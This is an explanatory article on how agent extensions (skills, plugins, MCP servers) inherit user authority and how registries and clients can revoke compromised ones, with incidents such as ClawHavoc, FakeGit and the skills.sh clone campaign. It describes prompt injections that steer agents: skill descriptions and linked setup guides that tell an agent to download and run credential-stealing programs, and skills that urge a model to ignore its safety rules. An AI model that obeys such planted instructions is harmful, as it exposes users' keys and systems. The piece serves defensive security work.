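# Revoking compromised agent extensions: withdrawing authority from skills and plugins

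## Agent extensions and the authority they inherit

An AI agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and calls online services, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The program that runs the model and carries out its actions is the agent client. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Users add capabilities to a client by installing extensions, most of which other people have written. An extension acts with permissions that belong to the user. If its author turns out to be malicious, or an attacker takes over the author's account, someone has to withdraw those permissions from the extension, and deleting it from a catalogue leaves them in place.

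### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

A skill is a folder. The one file it must contain, SKILL.md, opens with a short header giving a name and a description, and continues with instructions in ordinary prose, such as how to extract the tables from a PDF. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. By the count of Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, several dozen products now read it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. (Researchers use the word more loosely. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, finds it attached to at least six structurally different things. The SKILL.md folder matters for revocation because strangers publish it and users install it.)

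Installing a skill means putting its folder in a directory the client searches. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* lists locations including the user's home directory, a project's code repository and a directory that an administrator controls. Everyone who clones a repository gets the skills in it, whether or not they wanted them. The client can also download skills from the user's online account.

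Installing a plugin can add skills, helper agents, hooks, monitors and MCP servers all at once, according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*. Hooks are actions, usually shell commands, that the client runs on set events, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. A hook can therefore run without the model choosing to use the plugin. A monitor is a shell command that runs for the whole session, outside any sandbox, and passes each line of its output to the model.

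An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which dates from November 2024. Each tool has a name, a description and typed parameters. The model uses a tool by supplying values for its parameters, whereas a skill gives the model written instructions to follow. Users typically install servers directly from source repositories, but a server inside a plugin starts automatically once the user enables the plugin. Some servers run as a process on the user's computer, while others run on their operator's machines and communicate over HTTP.

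An extension that runs on the user's computer uses the user's permissions. When the client starts a script, the operating system treats it as the user's own process, even if a stranger wrote it, and lets it do whatever the user may do unless something confines it. A remote MCP server has no such direct access, and instead works through what the agent sends it and any accounts the user has connected.

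### One skill, from installation to its first command

Anthropic's documentation includes a small example skill that draws a chart from a file of numbers. Suppose a user finds such a skill in a registry and copies its folder into the skills directory under their home directory.

The user approves a skill by copying it onto a machine, having read the description and perhaps skimmed SKILL.md. The skill is then available in every later session on that machine, in all the user's projects.

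Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how the client puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message, when a session starts. The Agent Skills specification allows descriptions of up to 1,024 characters, so a skill's author can put a few sentences in front of the model in every session, even if the skill is never used. Li and colleagues observe that a hostile instruction in the description can work without the skill being activated, and that a reviewer who reads the body carefully but skims the header has inspected the less consequential part.

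When the user then asks for a chart, the model compares the request with the skill descriptions and selects this one. The client loads all of SKILL.md into the model's context, the text it works from. Nothing in this step checks who wrote the skill. The author can now direct the model, and in Claude Code this continues across later turns because the text enters the conversation as a message and stays there. The client does not read the file again.

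SKILL.md contains an instruction to run a bundled script. Claude Code normally needs the user's approval to run shell commands, though not to read files. But the skill's author, not the user, has named this script in the `allowed-tools` line of the example skill's header, so it runs without a prompt. The permission lapses when the user sends the next message and returns the next time the skill runs. Anthropic warns that a skill's author can use this line to give it broad tool access, and that in non-interactive runs the client honours the line even in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. The author can now run code under the user's account. The model sees only the script's output, never its source, so it cannot detect a script that does something else as well as drawing the chart.

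In the last step, the script gains access to credentials. If the figures sit in cloud storage, the script needs an access token to fetch them. Developers commonly keep such tokens in environment variables, which a process inherits from the program that started it, or in files at predictable locations in the home directory. The script can read the token it needs and, in an unconfined client, the others too. It can then use whatever authority those tokens carry on remote services for as long as they remain valid. If the client had prompted the user, the prompt would have covered the command but not what the command then read.

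### What a single approval grants

Li and colleagues argue that all this rests on one act of consent. In their notation, *D* is the set of actions that a skill declares in its description and header, and *A* is the set of all actions open to the agent (file operations, network calls, starting other programs). The user approves *D*, but the skill receives *A*. The difference, *A* minus *D*, is authority that nobody knowingly gave.

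According to them, three features of the grant make the gap worse. It persists, so a new session needs no new approval. It covers every action, from reading a file to encrypting the disk. It is also tied to the skill's identity rather than to a specific version of its content, so anyone who later changes the files inherits the consent the user gave to the old ones.

This is an analysis of published specifications, documentation and incident reports, not a test of clients, and it needs qualifying for Claude Code. The claim about changed content holds up well. The client watches its skill directories and loads an edited SKILL.md during the running session, and Anthropic's documentation mentions no new approval. The claim that an activated skill directs actions without confirmation of each one is too strong, because by default the user must still approve shell commands and file edits that no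 rule or header line has approved in advance. Users can also write rules that forbid particular tools, and according to Anthropic's *permission modes* these rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all prompts. In this client, a single approval reliably gives a skill lasting influence over the model, but how much of that influence turns into action depends on the user's settings and patience with approval prompts.

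In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` line only removes permission prompts for the tools it names, and every tool stays available. Li and colleagues instead treat the line as a restriction that an author declares and some clients ignore. In their account, Claude Code applies it, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read it. The specification marks the field as experimental and leaves support to each client, which is one reason the programmer Willison (2025) called the document "quite heavily under-specified".

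Li and colleagues set skills beside MCP and beside ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024 and which share little but the name with the bundles described above. Their comparison covers nine properties. The ones that bear most on revocation are these:

| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the extension | Typed list of operations | Typed tools with prose descriptions | Free prose, often with scripts |
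| Force of what the author declares | Operations not on the list are unreachable | Limits what the client may request, not what the server itself touches | Name and description only; tool list optional, with no defined enforcement |
| Duration of approval | One conversation | From installation; prompts for each call left to the client | From installation, across sessions and changes of content |
| Place where code runs | Provider's servers | Remote or on the user's machine | Managed environment or the user's machine |
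| Review before publication | Mandatory | None | None in the major community marketplaces |

ChatGPT plugins come out best in every row, but few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Li and colleagues attribute the low adoption partly to the programming skill plugins required and the limits on what they could express. These are nearly the same features that made plugins safe. A format that anyone can write in plain prose spreads faster, but it leaves much more to withdraw when something goes wrong.

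The skill format lets each client choose where a skill's code runs, so the same folder can be a small problem in one client and a large one in another. Li and colleagues describe a SKILL.md that runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's programming interface, but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code has since added modes that confine file and network access, but the user has to turn them on. These modes limit what a command can reach once it runs, while separate permission prompts determine whether it runs at all.

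Even within Claude Code, the treatment of a skill depends on where it came from. SKILL.md can contain commands that the client runs before the model sees the text. If the skill came from the user's online account, the client runs these commands in an isolated cloud session but refuses to run them on the user's machine. Skills don't have to state which files and services they need, so neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell from a skill's folder whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough.

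### Malicious, taken over or merely vulnerable

A malicious extension is built to do harm, so no version of it is worth keeping, and its publisher's other work is suspect. In December 2025, the security research group Cato CTRL built a demonstration skill described as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware while returning a normal-looking result to the agent. Criminals have since spread malicious skills through public registries on a large scale.

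A hijacked extension was legitimate until an attacker took it over. The attacker steals the author's credentials, or claims an account name the author has abandoned, and publishes malicious code as a routine update. Users already trust the extension, so the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into installing something new. Versions published before the takeover may be safe.

A vulnerable extension is written in good faith but contains a flaw. The security firm SafeDep demonstrated one that is easy to miss. A skill's script names a package it depends on but not which version, so if an attacker later publishes a malicious version, the next run fetches it even though no file in the skill has changed. Liu and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of them. Revoking every flawed skill would therefore have removed about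 a quarter of that sample.

It can be hard to tell these cases apart. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents with a skill whose files were clean. The files sent the agent to a web page for documentation, and the researchers put the payload on that page after the skill had passed review. Every scanner they tried cleared the skill. To anyone examining the folder, the author would have seemed careless at worst.

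### What there is to withdraw

Removing an extension from a registry stops new users from getting it there but changes nothing on machines that already have a copy. A skill is a directory of plain files, and the format has no mechanism for notifying those machines of a takedown.

An update replaces an extension's content but leaves the trust placed in it unchanged. Updating is the right remedy for a vulnerable extension, but it doesn't help while an attacker controls the updates.

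Uninstalling an extension removes one copy from one machine, whether the user does it or a vendor does it remotely. How to uninstall it depends on where the copy came from. For example, if a Claude Code user deletes the folder of a skill that came from their online account, the next synchronisation will restore it unless they also turn the skill off in the account.

Cancellation stops a running task or tool call but leaves the permission behind it in place, so the agent may start the same task again a minute later.

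Revocation withdraws the trust or authority itself before it expires. To be useful, the revocation must reach everyone who relies on that trust or authority. Li and colleagues conclude that, for skills, this would require a channel that the specification does not define.

Revoking the chart skill means removing its registry listing, so that no one else installs it, and the installed copy on each machine, which the next session would otherwise load. Its live permissions also have to be withdrawn. These include the cloud token, any hooks that the skill registered for the rest of the session, and perhaps a "don't ask again" answer to a prompt, which Claude Code stores permanently for that project and command. The instructions from SKILL.md also remain in any conversation that has already loaded them. The work and data left behind need attention too: a helper agent still running in the background,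 copies of the user's keys on someone else's server, or a line that the script added to CLAUDE.md. Claude Code reads that file of standing instructions at the start of each session, so the added line will keep steering the agent after the skill is removed.

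## Deciding what to revoke and who may revoke it

A revocation starts with an entry on a list of what agent clients should stop trusting. The entry can cover as little as one exact file or as much as everything a publisher has released. If it is too narrow, the attacker can carry on with a slightly altered file or a new name, but an entry that is too broad disables sound extensions that people depend on.

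### What a revocation entry can name

The narrowest entry names a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different digest. A skill's digest has to cover every file in its folder. The other units are broader:

| The entry names | What it catches | What it misses | Innocent users it hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file digest | Every identical copy, whatever its name or source | Any altered copy; anything the file fetches later | Almost none |
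| One version | That release, for everyone who has it | The attacker's next release; copies under other names | Few, if another safe version exists |
| Every version under a name | Later updates as well | Clones under other names | Users of safe versions from before a takeover |
| A publisher account | Everything the account has published in that registry | Attackers with many accounts | Users of the publisher's sound extensions |
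| A signing key | Everything that carries the key's signature, including copies from outside the registry | Unsigned extensions; work under another key | Users of anything the owner signed before a thief got the key |
| A remote address | Every extension that depends on the address, whoever published it | The same content at a new address | Everyone with legitimate business at a shared address |

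What to revoke depends on what went wrong. If an extension is merely vulnerable, a revocation entry for the affected versions is usually enough, because the author can publish a corrected one. After a hijack, each of the attacker's versions needs an entry, and the name needs to be blocked until the author regains the account so that the attacker can't keep publishing. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found one server in the official MCP registry that had published 1,159 versions.

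Some attackers spread malicious extensions across so many accounts that blocking any one account removes little. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign called FakeGit, in which the security firm Island counted about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of them posing as skills or MCP servers. The 7,600 repositories belonged to about 6,600 accounts, so blocking an account would have removed little more than one repository on average. The repositories also had more than 600 listings across several registries, and a revocation entry in one registry would have left the listings in the others.

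Account entries are more useful against extensions that haven't misbehaved yet. On skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, attackers cloned existing skills, kept the copies harmless until people had installed them, and then added instructions to steal credentials. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, researchers at Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty package names, apparently reserved for later attacks. An empty package has no file to fingerprint, so only an entry for its name or account can block it in advance.

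Few agent extensions are signed. Kraishan lists signing among the safeguards that the MCP ecosystem largely lacks, so revoking a signing key would affect few extensions. Where signatures do exist, a code-signing system can attach a date to the revocation so that files signed before then stay valid.

A revocation entry for a remote address must name the account and the repository, not just the host. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that GitHub hosted 99 per cent of the servers in four large MCP catalogues, so blocking the whole host would disable nearly all of them.

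### When the harmful content is outside the extension

A digest covers only the hashed files. The security firm AIR exploited this in its June 2026 test of a skill with clean files. After people had installed the skill, AIR rewrote the linked web page, which left the skill's digest unchanged.

The method is better supported by evidence than its scale. The figure of 26,000 agents and the claim that AIR could have taken full control of them both come from AIR, whose payload only collected email addresses. The Hacker News (2026) treats both claims as unconfirmed and notes that AIR was launching a skill marketplace. But it reports that others have independently demonstrated the same blind spot and that criminals had been using the trick for months. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the pull request, the review and the skill file on GitHub, and attributes the weakness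 to the time between review and use.

Once someone has discovered a skill that links to an attacker's page, a digest entry stops that skill but not a second one that links to the same page. An entry for the page's address covers both skills, but only until the attacker moves the page. A useful revocation therefore lists both the skill's digest and the page's address.

Approvals are harder to repair. If an employer's catalogue lists the skill's digest as reviewed, the digest still matches after a linked page has changed, so the client still accepts the skill. A registry could require authors to put all instructions inside the folder. It could also record a digest of each linked page and require a new review when the page changes, although a web server can send one page to the checker and another to the agent.

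A remote MCP server leaves nothing on the user's machine to hash, and its operator can change the code at any time. A client could hash the tool definitions the server sends, meaning the names, descriptions and parameters the model reads, but the official registry has nothing to compare them with. The registry's format has no field for tool definitions, so Kraishan found none in its 72,606 version records.

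### What stands behind a name

Revoking an extension by name depends on the name continuing to refer to the same thing. Two censuses of the official MCP registry give some idea of how often names do.

Kraishan took a snapshot of the whole registry in August 2026, covering 21,643 servers with version records going back to September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next on three fields: description, packages and remote address. At least one field changed on 51.1 per cent of these servers. Silent changes, in which the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed, occurred on 40.6 per cent. On 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent, the host changed but the name stayed the same.

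Most of these changes are probably harmless. Any rewording of a description counts as a silent change, and 36.4 per cent of the servers had one. Kraishan also expects that most of the 370 moves were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and installed clients get no notice of either. Kraishan recommends that registries treat a change of host as a breaking release that requires the user to consent again.

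*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports 120 observations of 19,099 servers in the same registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9 per cent of server records had changed in some way and 3.3 per cent had a new description. Three-quarters of the servers never changed during the 89 days, while the 5 per cent that changed most accounted for 61 per cent of all changes.

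The two results are closer than they look because Kraishan's 51 per cent leaves out every server with only one version. The same 4,547 servers make up 21 per cent of the whole registry, not far from the quarter that changed in Bharti's panel. Neither study observed the live tools, so both count a server as stable if its behaviour changed but its registry record did not.

Server names also disappear from the registry and come back. In Bharti's panel, 885 servers were missing from at least one observation, but only 133 were still missing at the end. Bharti counted 778 reappearances across 764 names. In 12 of these the server came back with a different description, and in 43 some part of the record was different. The rest came back identical, which suggests brief technical faults. Bharti recorded digests of the content but not who owned each name, so even the 12 may be ordinary edits. A revocation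 entry should therefore stay in force after its name disappears from the registry, since the name will probably return.

A newcomer can't claim a vanished name without controlling the account or domain behind it. The registry ties about 72 per cent of names to a GitHub account and the rest to a verified internet domain. But accounts can change hands. Li and Gao studied 67,057 servers on six other registries in mid-2025. Four of these are catalogues that only link to code hosted elsewhere, and 1,379 of their links were dead. In 212 cases the link led to a GitHub account that anyone could re-register, because GitHub frees a deleted account's name after 90 days. The catalogues still listed the deleted servers as active.

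Li and Gao found another 304 accounts whose owners had moved to a new name and left the old one free. GitHub forwards visitors from the old address until someone else claims the old name and recreates the repository. Li and Gao did not measure how often attackers had used any of these opportunities for a hijack.

An attacker who reuses a trusted account name inherits the approvals people gave its former owner, and an honest newcomer who reuses a revoked name can inherit the revocation. GitHub also gives each account a permanent number, so an entry that records both the name and the number can tell the two owners apart.

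### Who can revoke

The publisher usually knows the code best and can withdraw a faulty version at once. But a malicious publisher won't, and after a hijack the attacker controls the publisher's account. A registry can reduce the damage by letting an account revoke its own releases immediately but requiring a separate check before the account can restore one.

The registry receives reports about many publishers and can act against a whole account, though only within its own catalogue. After Zenity's warning, Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but people who had installed them still had to delete their copies by hand.

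The vendor of an agent client may be able to disable installed copies of an extension, wherever they came from, if the client checks a list that the vendor maintains. A mistaken entry would disable the extension for every user of that client at once. Users of other clients that read the same format would keep running it.

An employer can block an extension for its own staff without proving anything against the publisher. Island advises companies to build a catalogue of reviewed skills and MCP servers. If staff may install only what is in the catalogue, the employer can withdraw an extension by deleting its entry, and an error affects nobody outside the company.

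Users can remove an extension from their own machines without asking anyone, but they often have the least information, and their agents may recommend malicious extensions. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, both gave the same malicious repository as their top recommendation.

Revoking an extension should require more evidence when a mistake would affect more people. An employer can reasonably act on a suspicion, but a vendor needs stronger evidence before disabling an extension for all its users.

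### Evidence, holds and appeals

A scanner's warning is weak evidence by itself. Kraishan checked 294 of one scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 56 per cent. For command injection, a flaw that lets outside input run as a command, only 7 of 42 findings were real.

Scanners also disagree. ClawHub, the main registry for skills used with the agent client OpenClaw, runs three scanners and has a language model weigh their results. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) cites OpenClaw's finding that 81.9 per cent of flagged skills had a warning from only one scanner, and 0.69 per cent had warnings from all three. In Taneja and Weber's analysis of 66,192 ClawHub skills, 53.4 per cent had at least one suspicious or malicious rating. Revoking skills on a single warning would therefore remove about half the registry, while waiting for all three scanners to agree would leave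 almost all the flagged skills available.

Evidence goes out of date as well. Bharti's scanner judges registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts concerned text that the registry no longer published. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had read an old copy of the registry. New text may mean that the publisher fixed the problem, rebranded the product or started hiding something, and a digest can't show which. The scanner now marks such verdicts as stale, but a failing verdict stands until a new check replaces it.

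An early count had put the number at 781, but 34 of those were false alarms because the scanner had trimmed spaces before computing its digests and the program checking them had not. The same mismatch in a revocation list would let a revoked file through.

A registry that is still gathering evidence can hold an extension before making a final decision. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* allows holds on a listing or a whole publisher after severe findings or policy problems. A hold may hide existing content or keep the publisher's later releases hidden until someone reviews them. Moderators can lift the hold if they confirm a false positive. ClawHub also has quarantined and revoked states.

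One publisher in the ClawHub data has at least 506 skills. If an attacker stole that account, a publisher-wide hold would keep poisoned updates away from new users, but it could also hide hundreds of sound skills. That is probably acceptable for a few days, but a permanent hold would punish the publisher for the theft of its account.

ClawHub has three routes for publishers who object. If a scanner has marked a version as malicious, the publisher can download the scan results, correct the listing and upload a new version. Banned publishers can use an appeal form. Disputes over who owns a name go through a separate process, in which staff review proof and may transfer, rename or quarantine it. OpenClaw's policy sets no deadline for these decisions and doesn't provide for review by anyone outside ClawHub, so a wrongly accused publisher has to persuade the organisation that made the accusation.

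The power to revoke can also be misused. A competitor can file false reports, and someone who has stolen a publisher's account can withdraw the last good version to push users towards a bad one. A registry or client vendor could block a rival's extension and call it a safety measure. To deal with false reports, OpenClaw accepts reports only from signed-in users and may act against accounts that abuse reporting. Misuse by the registry or vendor needs other checks, such as a public record of who revoked what and on what evidence, and a way for employers to override a revocation for their own staff.

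### When to limit an action instead

An organisation can have good reason to forbid what an extension does even when there are no good grounds for anyone to revoke it. Taneja and Weber searched 29,257 ClawHub skills that all three scanners and the judging model had rated clean, and found 705 that tell the agent to do something many organisations would not allow it to do unattended. Of these, 658 tell it to download code from the network and run it. Most of the others tell it to read credentials or run destructive commands.

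Taneja and Weber checked 100 of the 705 skills by hand. Their detector was right about 92, and none of the 92 showed signs of malice. One publisher produced 506 of the 705 and repeated the same installation command in all of them. The other 199 came from 134 publishers. Taneja and Weber base their claim that organisations forbid these actions on two published security standards, and they did not survey any organisations.

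Revoking these skills would be a mistake. A typical one installs a vendor's command-line program by downloading a script and running it, which is a common way to install software. A two-person start-up might accept that practice where a bank would not. A registry has to make one decision for both, whereas a limit on running downloaded scripts lets each organisation choose and keeps the skill available for its other uses.

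Taneja and Weber tested such a limit with their own company's product, a gate that classifies each command before the agent runs it. The agent attempted a forbidden action with 23 of 53 cleared skills, and the gate stopped it every time. The test was small and used only one model, and they do not claim the gate would withstand an attacker who knew its rules.

Other harms call for revocation because a gate that checks one command at a time would miss them. Taneja and Weber describe one skill that sends messages to a recipient its author has written into the text, and another that automates an account while avoiding detection, using steps that all look ordinary. For doubtful cases, they suggest combining the two controls, so that an employer requires human approval for every action by a skill the registry has not cleared. They have not measured how well this works.

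As with AIR's skill, whoever controls the remote scripts used by the 658 skills that download and run code can change those scripts after review. That possibility alone doesn't justify revoking the skills. But if one of the scripts became malicious, an organisation that already blocked downloaded code would be protected before anyone wrote a revocation entry.

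## Removing an extension from its registry

The fastest step in revoking an extension is usually a takedown, which removes it from the registry that offers it. Package registries such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust have long experience with takedowns. Several of their methods are deliberately weak, because software breaks when a package it depends on disappears. In March 2016, a programmer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package, from npm, and builds of thousands of dependent projects failed until npm restored it.

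### Yanking, deletion, quarantine and retraction

Removal methods differ mainly in how they treat a pinned install, which specifies an exact version. Many projects pin through a lockfile, a generated record of every package version a build used. Mirrors, servers that keep their own copies of a registry's files, also complicate removal.

Yanking marks a version as one that nobody should newly choose. Under PEP 592, the Python standard for yanking, an installer skips a yanked version unless the user asks for exactly that version. If they do, pip, the usual Python installer, installs it and prints a warning. Cargo, Rust's package manager, is stricter. A project whose lockfile already lists a yanked version can keep downloading it, but a new project can't select it even by naming it exactly.

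Deleting a package removes its files from the registry. Since the left-pad incident, npm has let authors delete a package freely only within its first 72 hours and if no other package depends on it. npm's staff can remove malicious versions at any time. If the whole package was malicious, they usually publish an empty placeholder under its name, so that nobody else can claim the name and new installs fetch something harmless.

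PyPI's administrators quarantine a project when they suspect it contains malware but haven't finished investigating. The index stops offering the project's files, and the owner can't upload new ones. If the suspicion proves wrong, an administrator can restore the project.

Go is a programming language whose modules (packages) are stored in ordinary code repositories, mostly on GitHub. A module's author retracts bad versions by publishing a newer version that lists them. Go's tools then skip the retracted versions when they look for the latest release, but a build that already requires one can still download it.

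| | New install | Pinned install | Mirror | Existing copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yank (PyPI) | Skips the version | Succeeds, with a warning | May drop the file, or keep it with the yank mark | Unchanged |
| Yank (Cargo) | Skips the version | Succeeds from an existing lockfile, otherwise fails | Can keep the file | Unchanged |
| Deletion (npm) | Gets a remaining version or the placeholder | Fails | May still serve its stored copy | Unchanged |
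| Quarantine (PyPI) | Fails | Fails | May still serve its stored copy | Unchanged |
| Retraction (Go) | Skips the version | Succeeds | Keeps the file by design | Unchanged |

Yanking and retraction suit a flawed version whose users need time to move to a better one, but they work poorly against malware. Many companies build their software on a fresh machine each time, and if the lockfile lists a malicious version, every build installs it again. Also, only someone who controls the module can publish the list of retracted versions, and a malicious author has no reason to do so.

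### Malicious Go modules that outlived their source

By default, Go's tools download modules through Google's public proxy, which keeps copies so that builds still work if the original repository disappears. A malicious module hosted on GitHub can therefore remain available through the proxy after GitHub removes its repository.

*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) measured the consequences in a campaign that ran in waves from March 2025. The attackers copied legitimate modules into their own GitHub accounts and added a hidden downloader. As soon as a program that imported one of these copies started, the downloader ran and fetched more malware from one of 20 domains. Fake stars, GitHub's marks of approval, made some of the copies look popular.

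Between March and June 2025, Bae and Yagemann searched GitHub by hand for code typical of the downloader. They then looked through the accounts that had starred the malicious repositories and often found more that way. After they discarded 11 repositories in which the attackers had botched the insertion, 2,113 remained.

Next they searched from the proxy's side, starting with 12.3 million index entries from July 2024 to mid-July 2025. They kept only modules that shared a name with a module under another owner and had first appeared on or after 1 March 2025, which left 60,232 candidates. They downloaded these from the proxy, or from GitHub when the proxy failed. Their scanner pieced together commands that the attackers had split into fragments, and flagged any that downloaded a program and ran it. Of the 2,297 hits, 2,289 were malicious module versions and eight were ordinary installers for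 tools such as Docker and Homebrew.

The two searches had only 390 items in common, matched by owner and repository name. This overlap is the cleanest test of whether modules survive, because Bae and Yagemann had checked those repositories on GitHub in June and found 74 gone. In July the proxy still served all 74. The sample is small and comes from a single campaign, but the order of events makes another explanation unlikely.

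Their larger figure is weaker evidence. By August, 1,586 of the 2,289 versions had no accessible repository on GitHub. The July download logs show that the proxy had served 1,577 of them. The other nine had come from GitHub, so the logs don't show whether the proxy would have served them too. 1,577 is therefore a lower bound on the versions that had reached the proxy and lost their source by August. But some of the repositories may still have been online during the July downloads, and Bae and Yagemann did not systematically query the proxy again after the August check. Their abstract says these versions "remained retrievable", which is probably true given how the proxy works and what happened to the 74, but they tested it only for the 74.

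Removing a repository from GitHub sometimes helped. Of the 2,113 repositories found by hand, 1,723 had no match in the proxy data. The proxy holds only what someone has requested through it, so for many of these the repository may have been the only public source. But Bae and Yagemann's index data covered a limited period and would not show copies on private proxies.

GitHub was also a poor place to look for malicious versions. The manual search had missed 1,899 of the 2,289, and by August only 703 had repositories that an investigator could inspect. After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still live, and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions on the proxy. The researchers did not measure how many developers had used any of the malicious versions.

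They propose that Go add a signal for each version showing whether its source is still reachable and when someone last checked. They also propose a machine-readable list of every removal from the proxy, giving the module's path and version and the time it was removed.

Skills are harder to withdraw than Go modules. Google can withdraw a Go module from the proxy that most developers use by default, and its index shows which versions exist. Copies of a skill may be in other people's repositories, on sites that duplicate registry listings and in home directories, and no central index lists where they are.

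### What ClawHub's removal states do

A release on ClawHub can be held, hidden, quarantined or revoked. According to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, all four mean in practice that the release is not fully available on "public install surfaces", the places where people find and install extensions. Users should not install it until the owner resolves the problem or moderators restore it. OpenClaw does not explain how a quarantined release differs from a revoked one. Both are more like PyPI's quarantine than a withdrawal of authority, since they concern what people can install next.

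OpenClaw's moderation rules describe no effect on copies that users already have. The audits described in OpenClaw's *Security Audits* are meant to help users decide, before installing an extension, whether it is safe enough. For plugins, ClawHub may publish a digest so that the client can verify its download. A client could later use the same digest to recognise a revoked copy, but OpenClaw mentions the digest only as a check on downloads.

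ClawHub's rules include "token revocation" as a penalty for severe abuse. This revokes the tokens that account holders use to access ClawHub's API, which stops a banned publisher from uploading more skills. It doesn't revoke the cloud or email tokens that an installed skill can read on a user's machine.

OpenClaw does not normally disclose vulnerabilities in the ClawHub service, but it issues a public warning when users need to protect themselves, for example by changing credentials. It may do so when a platform failure lets malicious content reach users, though the warning helps only those who see it and act on it.

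### ClawHavoc and its three counts

ClawHub had to remove skills en masse early on. According to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish.

The campaign got its name from *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), a report by the security firm Koi on every skill then in the registry. Most of the malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools or updaters, with professional-looking documentation. Under the heading "Prerequisites", the attackers told users to install a helper program first. On Windows this was a trojan in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't easily scan. On a Mac it was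 Atomic Stealer, a commercial program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Three totals for malicious skills on ClawHub circulate, and they measure different things:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, 335 of them from ClawHavoc |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Malicious packages found in ClawHub's historical repository, including removed ones |
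| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Koi's running total as ClawHub grew past 10,700 skills, from all campaigns |

Only Koi's two counts can be compared over time, and the rise between them reflects both new uploads and continued scanning. The full set of counts, from 341 to 1,184, does not show steady growth, because Antiy's count, the largest, predates Koi's second by eleven days. Antiy searched the registry's history, while Koi began with the skills available at the time. The two firms also judged separately what was malicious, and a package in Antiy's count may not correspond to a single skill in Koi's.

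Antiy attributes the 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067 (90 per cent). Blocking accounts would have worked far better here than against FakeGit, which used thousands.

The cleanup was fast but incomplete. Koi gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills, and the maintainers announced by 3 February that they had removed the relevant skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy could still reach 60 packages from one of the 12 accounts, which users had downloaded a total of 14,285 times.

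A second security firm, Snyk, similarly found that some malicious skills remained available. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills, including a historical copy of ClawHub, and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Eight of the 76 were still publicly available to install on 5 February, the date of the report. The team didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged, so the 76 are not a full count. Two of the eight took no directly harmful action, but they inserted hidden characters into the agent's messages and tried to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules.

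Four of the eight skills, including `base-agent` and `bybit-agent`, also appear in Koi's list. Six came from three accounts that Antiy counts among its 12, and three of those six came from the account that had uploaded the first malicious skill in January. If ClawHub had hidden everything from an account as soon as moderators confirmed one malicious skill, at least those three should have been hidden.

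During the attack, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a button for reporting skills. According to Antiy, ClawHub automatically hides a skill once three different users have reported it. This can be faster than waiting for a moderator, but it only works after several people have noticed the problem, and three people acting together could hide a competitor's skill. Antiy considers the measure necessary but far from sufficient.

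Koi released a skill called Clawdex that checks already installed skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. Users had to hear about Clawdex and install it themselves, so it reached only people who already suspected a problem.

### The skills.sh campaign of July 2026

The second large case was the campaign of cloned skills on skills.sh, Vercel's registry. By then the registry listed more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the most detailed account of the campaign. On 2 July an attacker registered a domain and a GitHub organisation whose names resembled Paperclip's, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code, including its skills.

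The copied skills were harmless when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. By 11 July the leading skill was eighth on the registry's trending list, and that day the attacker added the same setup guide to seven folders in the repository. The guide contained instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets.

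The main skill files described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only those files would not have seen the malicious command in the guide.

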